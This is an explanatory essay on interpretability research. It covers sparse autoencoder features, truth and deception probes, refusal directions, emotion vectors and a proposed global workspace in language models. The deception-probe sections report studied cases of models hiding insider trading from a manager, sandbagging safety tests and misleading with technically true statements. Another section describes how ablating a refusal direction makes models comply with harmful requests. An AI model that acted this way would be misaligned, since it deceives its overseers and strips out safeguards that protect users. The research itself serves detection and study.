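| Average with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Delayed matching is grouped with forward digit span under the first set of weights, but with the n-back under equal weights. Two researchers with the same purpose could still prefer different weights, so knowing the purpose is not enough to choose between these groupings.

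The fourth step is also undeveloped, which matters more because the criteria are open to dispute. Francken holds that the criteria used to build a grouping also establish its validity. If so, a grouping based on brain activity and expert opinion is valid because it fits them, and it is hard to see how it could fail. A stricter test would use evidence that was not used to build the groups. For example, researchers could check whether people's scores correlate more strongly within the groups than between them, or whether the groups help to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease.

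The method also starts partly from existing concepts, although Francken says that it does not presuppose a list of mental abilities. Its first step collects the tasks that researchers already associate with working memory. A task that draws heavily on the same ability but has always been called an attention task would never enter the analysis. Experts who judge how similar two tasks are will also rely on the concepts they learned as students.

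Francken expects realists to object that tasks belong together because of some underlying cause, not because of a researcher's purpose. She replies that this assumes too much about how mind and brain are related, and that anyone who looks for the cause in the brain will meet the abstraction and boundary problems. She adds that a single correct grouping is incompatible with pluralism. These replies are strongest against someone who expects brain data to yield one true list. They are weaker against Khalidi, who does not require mental categories to match brain mechanisms and accepts that several real categories can coexist. He could use all five steps and still ask, at the fourth, whether the groups predict anything that the researchers did not build into them.

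## What a named feature inside a language model represents

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can measure their activity far more completely than neuroscientists can measure a brain's, but they still have to decide what the activity represents. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a series of layers then changes these lists, partly by adding information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token in each of its twelve layers. Researchers can record these numbers exactly and rerun the same text with any of them changed.

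### Why single units are hard to name

The simplest approach is to treat each number as a unit and name it after whatever raises its value. A researcher runs many texts through the model and reads the ones that activate the unit most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how this can go wrong in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a unit seemed to share an obvious meaning, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The paper attributes this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of English, and recommends using several.

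A unit can also respond to unrelated things within one dataset, which researchers call polysemanticity. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explained this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across the units, and the directions overlap.

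Suppose a network has two units and represents three concepts with these invented directions:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in a concept's row and adding the results shows how strongly that concept is present. When a text is only about horses, the units have the values 1 and 0. The result is 1 for horses and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and later layers can ignore negative results. When a text is about horses and rain, the units have the values 0.5 and 0.87, and the result is 0.5 for both concepts and −1 for taxes. If all three concepts are present, their contributions to each unit cancel out and the information is lost, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are present at once. Unit 1 changes with all three concepts, so no single name would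 suit it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, researchers should name directions instead of units. To find the directions, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It learns a large set of features, known as a dictionary, and approximates the activity *x* for each token as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *d*₁, *d*₂, … are the directions of the features, and *z*₁, *z*₂, … are how active each feature is. Most activities are zero and none are negative. The constant *b* is the same for every token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 numbers per token. Only 80 to 320 features were active at a time.

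In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the approximation + λ × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first part measures how badly the sum approximates the activity, and the second penalizes the sum for using many features. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value leads to fewer active features but a worse approximation. In a newer version, called TopK, they instead keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Neither version uses information about concepts. Researchers hope that the directions that describe the activity accurately with few features are also the ones the language model uses.

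### Naming a feature and scoring the name

A dictionary has too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers usually ask another language model to do it. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which a feature was most active and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then collected 50 texts that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random texts that did not. A second copy of the model used only the description to predict which of these texts activated the feature. The description's score was the share of correct predictions.

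As with brain regions, there are two separate questions to ask about a feature. One is how often it is active when a text contains the concept, and the other is how often a text contains the concept when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 80 per cent of texts about earthquakes and 2 per cent of other texts. If researchers test it on 100 texts of each kind, 80 of the 82 texts that activate it will be about earthquakes. But suppose only one ordinary text in 1,000 is about earthquakes. A million ordinary texts would then give these results:

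| | About earthquakes | Not about earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 800 | 19,980 |
| Feature inactive | 200 | 979,020 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 texts that activate the feature, about 4 per cent, are about earthquakes. This follows from Bayes' rule, since only one text in 1,000 is about earthquakes to begin with. The 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly could still all be about earthquakes, so someone who read only those would think the label was perfect.

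The scoring test that Korznikov and colleagues used would probably catch this error, because its active texts include some with weak activity. But it could easily miss the opposite error. Another feature might be active only on texts about earthquakes, but on just one in ten of them. All 50 active texts would fit the label, and the 50 random inactive texts would probably include none about earthquakes, so the label would get a perfect score even though the feature misses most of the relevant texts. The test shows whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but gives little evidence of how many texts about the concept the feature misses.

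Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this second direction. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, without the feature's label, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. When people compared the originals with the new texts that did not activate the feature, they usually could not tell them apart, so poor writing does not explain the result.

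Only about 6 per cent of the well-labelled features had this problem, which suggests that a good label often works in both directions. But the researchers had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their original sample because the features were rare or stopped responding to shortened texts. The problem may therefore be either more common or less common in the whole dictionary. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average.

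### Splitting and absorption

A single concept can correspond to several features. When researchers train a larger dictionary, a feature from a smaller one often divides into more specific features. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. This causes little difficulty because researchers can recognize both features and combine them to study the letter in general.

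They also found a less obvious problem, which they named feature absorption. One feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens beginning with S, but on the token "short" it was inactive and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. They then removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, and switching off what remained had little effect. The "short" feature had therefore been carrying the first-letter information.

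This happens because training penalises active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, and the token "short" has one unit of each. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs activities of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between them, that feature alone gives the same approximation with an activity of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a feature that combines the word with its first letter, and leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

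Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for two other models. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features did not eliminate it. They studied only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so their rates may not apply to other concepts. But the same cause exists wherever one concept always comes with another, as algebra does with mathematics. A researcher using a "mathematics" feature to find mathematical texts might miss those about algebra.

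### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the right features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and if none of its features can be split into smaller ones.

Researchers compared feature dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, features unlike any already there tended to improve the approximation of the layer's activity, which showed that the smaller dictionary had left out some information. Other features from the larger dictionary mostly repeated what the smaller one contained, and helped only when they replaced the similar features already there.

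Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only one active feature, "blue square". Training favours the larger dictionary because it uses fewer active features, although it contains no new information.

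To find out whether this happens in a real model, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given the labels of a feature's parts correctly chose that feature's label from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts describe the features incompletely, accounting for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions.

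Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Francken makes a similar point about how finely to divide memory. The penalty on active features can itself produce combinations like "blue square", so the evidence is stronger against this kind of autoencoder finding canonical features than against such features existing.

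### Different features from the same data

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 33,000 features on a small model, Pythia 160M, changing only the seed. They matched each feature with one in the other dictionary and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42 per cent of the features had a match whose similarity was at least 0.7. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

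Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, and its label was about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never have found the first feature. TopK dictionaries also varied more between seeds than those from older autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty.

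Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and an easier criterion for a match.

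Removing the features that reappeared damaged the approximation and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. Unstable features were more often about parts of words, capital letters or punctuation. These results are good evidence that the dictionary is not entirely arbitrary, even though it depends on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different seeds occupied largely the same region of the space of possible activity, but the autoencoders had divided this region differently. In the same way, a position on a map can be described by its distance to the north and east, or to the north-east and south-east. Both descriptions give the same information, and neither is more correct. If an unstable feature is like one of these directions, its label may describe how one autoencoder divided the activity, when another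 division would work just as well.

### Several features with one label

Different features can also have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two models that Samuel Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in both models and many layers. Notes on these features described differences that the label left out. For example, some were active mainly in scientific texts and others in several languages.

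It would be a jingle error to assume that all 101 features do the same thing because they share the label "plural nouns". The usual score cannot detect this error, because the label may correctly predict when each feature is active. Many of the labelled features concerned grammatical number, so a random sample of features might share fewer labels. But most labels had three words or fewer, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will almost certainly contain many that fit the same short description.

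### Labels for random networks

A well-labelled feature may not reflect anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random connection strengths. The random copies could not predict text, but in the larger models, labels for their features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

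By contrast, the scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers kept the trained model but gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels for the random copies describe the input text. The word "horse" normally starts with the same numbers each time, and even a random network can preserve enough of this regularity for an autoencoder to find a "horse" feature.

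Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in the random copies tended to be active on one or a few tokens. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on average label scores, but it does not show that features in trained models are meaningless.

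Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison. They kept the language model as it was and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where it started. This version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder on four common tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
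| Accuracy of the approximation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted directions were less random than this comparison may suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. Fixing the directions completely made the approximation and the changes to facts clearly worse. But even fixed directions could recognize concepts well, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random features will happen to be associated with any given concept.

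They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features. An autoencoder can therefore approximate activity fairly well without finding most of the features that produced it.

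### Testing what a feature does

People who find sparse autoencoders useful can accept much of this evidence. Paulo and Belrose, for example, regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of everything the network represents. On this view, researchers should judge a feature by what happens when they change it, much as neuroscientists stimulate or disable part of a brain. The experiment on "short" shows the value of such tests. The feature's label referred only to the word, but when the researchers switched the feature off, they discovered that it also carried the first letter.

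The last test in the table is another example. Researchers take the activity for "Paris" in a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replace the values of selected features with those for "Tokyo". If the change works as intended, the model will place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. However, a program learns which features to replace from a very large number, so several features together may produce the right change even if none of them represents a country. This could explain why the restricted autoencoder did so well.

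Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related kind of dictionary to study how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas increased the activity of features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

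This gives much better evidence than a label score does that the Texas features carry the information the model uses to answer. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, because the researchers grouped related features by hand and another dictionary might divide "Texas" differently. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

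### Newer dictionaries and stricter scores

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make the dictionaries more dependable by collecting features from many training runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After a little further training, it approximated GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. A feature that reappears is less likely to be an accident of one seed, but it could still result from something all the runs share, such as the penalty that causes absorption.

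*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives each feature one value for a whole passage of 128 tokens and labels it with a shared topic, style or purpose instead of a particular word. To score a label, a language model reads four active and four inactive passages and picks those that fit it. This method should produce fewer labels that merely name a token, but a concept that occurs once in 1,000 passages will rarely appear in four inactive ones unless researchers look for it.

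*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to reject vague labels, such as "things" or "context words", and features whose strongest examples mix unrelated meanings. Researchers who filter features this way also need to report how many they reject, since a high average score for the remaining features would not describe the whole dictionary.

McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish a feature from similar ones. A language model would read two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and use the label to decide which is which. If both features respond to plural nouns in general, a model given the label "plural nouns" would do no better than guessing, even if the label had scored 0.95 on the usual test. McCann has not tried this on real features, and the proposed test would need about 32 times as many judgements per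 feature as the usual one.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar test. Besides random texts on which a feature is inactive, it uses texts that activate another feature with a similar direction but not the feature being tested. Two language models from different companies write labels and score each other's, so a label can't score well just because a model is scoring its own wording. The test covers 100 randomly chosen features and the 100 whose removal does the most damage, to check whether the features that matter most are also the ones researchers can name.

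## Whether a probe for truth, deception or emotion measures what its name says

Sparse autoencoders produce features that researchers then have to name. With a probe, researchers choose the name first. They collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, record a language model's activity on both, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds the results:

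score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

The *x* values are the model's activity, usually at one layer, and training sets the weights. If the score passes a threshold, the probe gives the text the label. The weights form a direction. A quick way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activity on one set of texts from the average on the other.

This subtraction is a contrast, so it includes everything that differs between the two sets. Deceptive texts may also follow different instructions, have a different topic or tone, or contain sentences that the model is less likely to write. In an invented example, unit 1 is 2 when the prompt contains an instruction to deceive and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 is 1 when the reply is false and 0 otherwise. If every deceptive training example has both the instruction and a false reply, and every honest one has neither, the weights are 2 and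 1, and a threshold of 2.5 separates the two sets perfectly.

| Reply | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with an instruction to deceive | 2 | 1 | 5 | Deceptive |
| True, without the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest |
| True, despite the instruction | 2 | 0 | 4 | Deceptive |
| False, without the instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 | Honest |

In the last two rows, which were not in the training data, the label depends on the instruction and not on whether the reply is true. Researchers could collect thousands more examples like the first two rows without discovering this.

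### Truth probes and negated sentences

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, then tested them on a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Both studies used small, nonlinear neural networks as probes. At LLaMA's last layer, probes trained on other subjects classified 83 per cent of statements about science correctly.

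The researchers then negated some of the statements, changing "the earth orbits the sun" to "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" and responded to whether the words belong together would produce this pattern. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60 per cent, depending on the layer.

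Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that does not need labels. It looks for a pattern that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation, as truth would. A probe that only detects whether a sentence contains "not" would also do this. At the last layer, the probe gave an average score of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, but it classified them correctly as true or false only 55 per cent of the time.

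Better training data can remove a particular confusion like this one, but researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence. Nearly all of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on such data as a probe for truth. People would most like to use a truth probe on disputed statements, where the two probes could produce different results.

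### Probes for deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, another Meta model. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another used short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model trades shares on inside information and hides this from its manager, or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

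The area under the curve, the chance that a deceptive reply scores higher than an honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. The results are impressive for a probe trained on such simple examples. But if deceptive replies are rare, most of the probe's alarms will be false, as with the feature for earthquakes.

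A high score also does not show what the probe detects. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined a dataset in which prompts told models to deceive. The models answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled "deceptive", so these examples may not have involved deception. A probe that detected false answers should have scored lower on them. In the larger of two models, the area under the curve was 1.000 for examples with confirmed deception and 0.998 for the others. The paper concludes that the probe detects the state produced by a deceptive prompt, whether or not the model goes on to deceive. The "true, despite the instruction" row in the invented example is a similar case.

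Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a probe from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by comparing the activity for the answers "Yes" and "No". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they used the reverse of the expected direction and chose it because of their results. Researchers who decide which end of a direction means "deceptive" by checking which scores better need further evidence that the direction represents deception at all.

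### Which replies count as deceptive

To test a deception probe, researchers need replies that they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough such replies. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has led to playing in the garden. To test whether the dog is being strategic, an observer could check whether it changes its approach when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to associate the name with wrong answers.

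Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. The reply is dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably treating the prompt as a writing exercise. When they asked the model who would most likely send prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers.

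A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed the model's beliefs about itself, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but not a lie. To label the reply, researchers would have to know what the model believed, which is what the probe is meant to find out.

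Some researchers therefore define lying more narrowly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from a dataset called Liars' Bench and counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition excludes wrong answers that come from ignorance, but it still assumes that the prompt has not changed the model's beliefs, and it leaves out lies the model tells without being instructed to deceive.

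Lying is also narrower than deceiving. Someone selling a car that has been in a crash might answer a question about accidents by saying, truthfully, that it passed its inspection last month. A perfect detector of false statements would not flag this answer. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

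### Tests on other datasets

Researchers can learn more about a probe by testing it on data that differ from its training data. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* notes that earlier studies often used closely related datasets. Such datasets can produce perfect but uninformative results. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, had an area under the curve of 1.0 on lies about others, such as science. All the lies used the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

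*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared more varied datasets, again using Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the five types. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks true and false statements the wrong way round. Its direction therefore carries some information about truth, and reversing its labels would give a score of 0.72.

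A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so poor transfer between datasets does not rule out a general direction for truth. But success on the datasets used in training is weaker evidence for such a direction than success on a new one, because the probe's direction may combine several properties that each help with some of the data.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of a probe that transfers to new datasets. They divided the activity of a smaller Llama model into components and found that a few of them were enough for good results on three new deception datasets. The components with the largest weights in the original probe seemed to reflect superficial features of its training texts. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the texts that activated each component most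 and least, and kept the components that seemed to be about deception in general. On a dataset about insider trading, this closed 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the best achievable probe, but on a dataset about deliberate underperformance it closed only 25 per cent.

The hardest tests use models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. According to a summary of the paper, most existing models of this type had not met that standard. Cooney also tested lie detectors on 31 models that lied in response to a prompt, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained liars, every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of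 0.82, partly because the study had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

The difference between prompted and trained lying fits the suspicion that many probes detect a deceptive prompt, but it could also mean that training changes how a model represents a lie. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look for a new direction that detects lies in several models trained to lie, then test it on prompted lies.

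Role-play causes similar failures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes on models playing characters who deny ordinary facts, and many of the probes failed. The paper proposes training probes on elementary facts, such as the symbols of chemical elements, with instructions that conflict with the correct answers. A probe then can't succeed just by detecting whether the model is following its instructions.

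### Steering, ablation and refusal

Even if a probe works on every dataset, the model may not use the information that the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them or invest according to them.

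To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activity along it and see what happens. If *x* is the activity and *d* is a direction of length 1, then

steering: new activity = *x* + *a* × *d*

ablation: new activity = *x* − (*x* · *d*) × *d*

Steering adds a chosen amount *a* of the direction. Ablation removes whatever amount is present, which is *x* · *d*, the same formula as a probe's score. For example, if *x* is (2, 1) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left in that direction.

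In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used both methods to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In 13 open models, removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that a single direction controls refusal.

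These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they do not show which concept it represents. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in leading to a refusal, so a direction that makes a model refuse could represent "this request is harmful", "refuse now", or a mixture of the two. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by including harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful, while steering along the refusal direction mostly made them refuse without changing that judgement.

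Also in 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They found several that worked independently of one another, as well as ranges of directions that had the same effect. The single direction found in 2024 still works, but finding one direction that changes a behaviour does not show that it is the only one, or that the behaviour's name describes it best. Jonas and Kording met a similar problem with their processor, where disabling a single transistor could stop a game even though the transistor represented nothing about the game.

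### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The researchers averaged the model's activity over these stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

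vector("afraid") = average("afraid" stories) − average(stories for all emotions)

They also removed the directions that together explained half of the variation in a set of neutral texts, because these directions probably had little to do with emotion.

Several tests support the vectors' names. The vectors responded to situations that suggested an emotion without mentioning it, such as a daughter's first steps for "happy". When a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. Only one digit differed, which rules out most explanations based on wording or style. But the user feels great, so the vector does not track the user's feelings, and "danger" would describe the result just as well as "terrified".

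The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where such a lead gives about a 77 per cent chance of winning. Steering with "hostile" lowered ratings by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand. This is good evidence that the model uses the vectors, but weaker evidence for 35 separate emotions, because a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant could produce much of the pattern. Such a scale accounted for more of the variation among the vectors than any other.

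Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on how people behave under an emotion, and do not claim that the model feels anything. They also looked for a lasting emotional state in a speaker, including speakers who hid what they felt. A probe trained on dialogues identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, and they concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. Its accuracy alone would have made it look like a successful probe for hidden emotion.

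The evidence from Claude fits a model that represents whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whoever has it, which is closer to what a novelist does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives further reasons to avoid the name "functional emotions". In people, the same emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity, whereas the vectors in Claude are consistent. Human emotions also reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, while the paper finds that the vectors change the model's output without reorganizing it in this way. A supporter of the name can reply that it concerns effects on behaviour, which the steering experiments do show. The disagreement is partly about how many of the effects of human emotion a state must have to deserve the name.

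### A "global workspace" in Claude

Global workspace theory holds that the human brain has many specialized processes working separately, and that a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace where all of these processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a similar workspace.

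For every token in the model's vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the chance of the model producing that token, then or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per token. J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions can describe. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

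The main evidence comes from replacing one word's direction with another's. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active although the word wasn't in the text. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, replacements produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues also split the activity for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the part inside brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally strong change to the part outside. This ruled out the possibility that any large change would have worked.

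Another experiment tested whether the model depends on the J-space only for some tasks. While the model answered questions about a Spanish text, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the text in Spanish when asked to. The researchers call continuing a text automatic and naming an author flexible, which fits the theory. But they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition, so it would no longer be evidence for the theory.

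Another claim of the theory is that every process can use what is in the workspace. To test this, the researchers made the same replacement, such as "China" for "France", in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials across several categories, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Replacements worked well for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match single words.

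Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, compare the J-space with the human workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They accept many of the similarities and call the finding a landmark, though it supports their own theory and they wrote at Anthropic's invitation (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They also describe important differences. Activity in the brain circulates and sustains itself, while in a language model it passes through the layers once for each token. The J-space holds about 25 words at a time, which may amount to only about six ideas, while people can usually keep three or four things in mind.

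The theory also predicts that something enters the workspace either completely or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with inputs that mixed two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activity changed gradually with the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model it switched sharply from one country to the other. The model's activity as a whole also switched, though somewhat less sharply than the J-space, so the switch is not specific to the supposed workspace.

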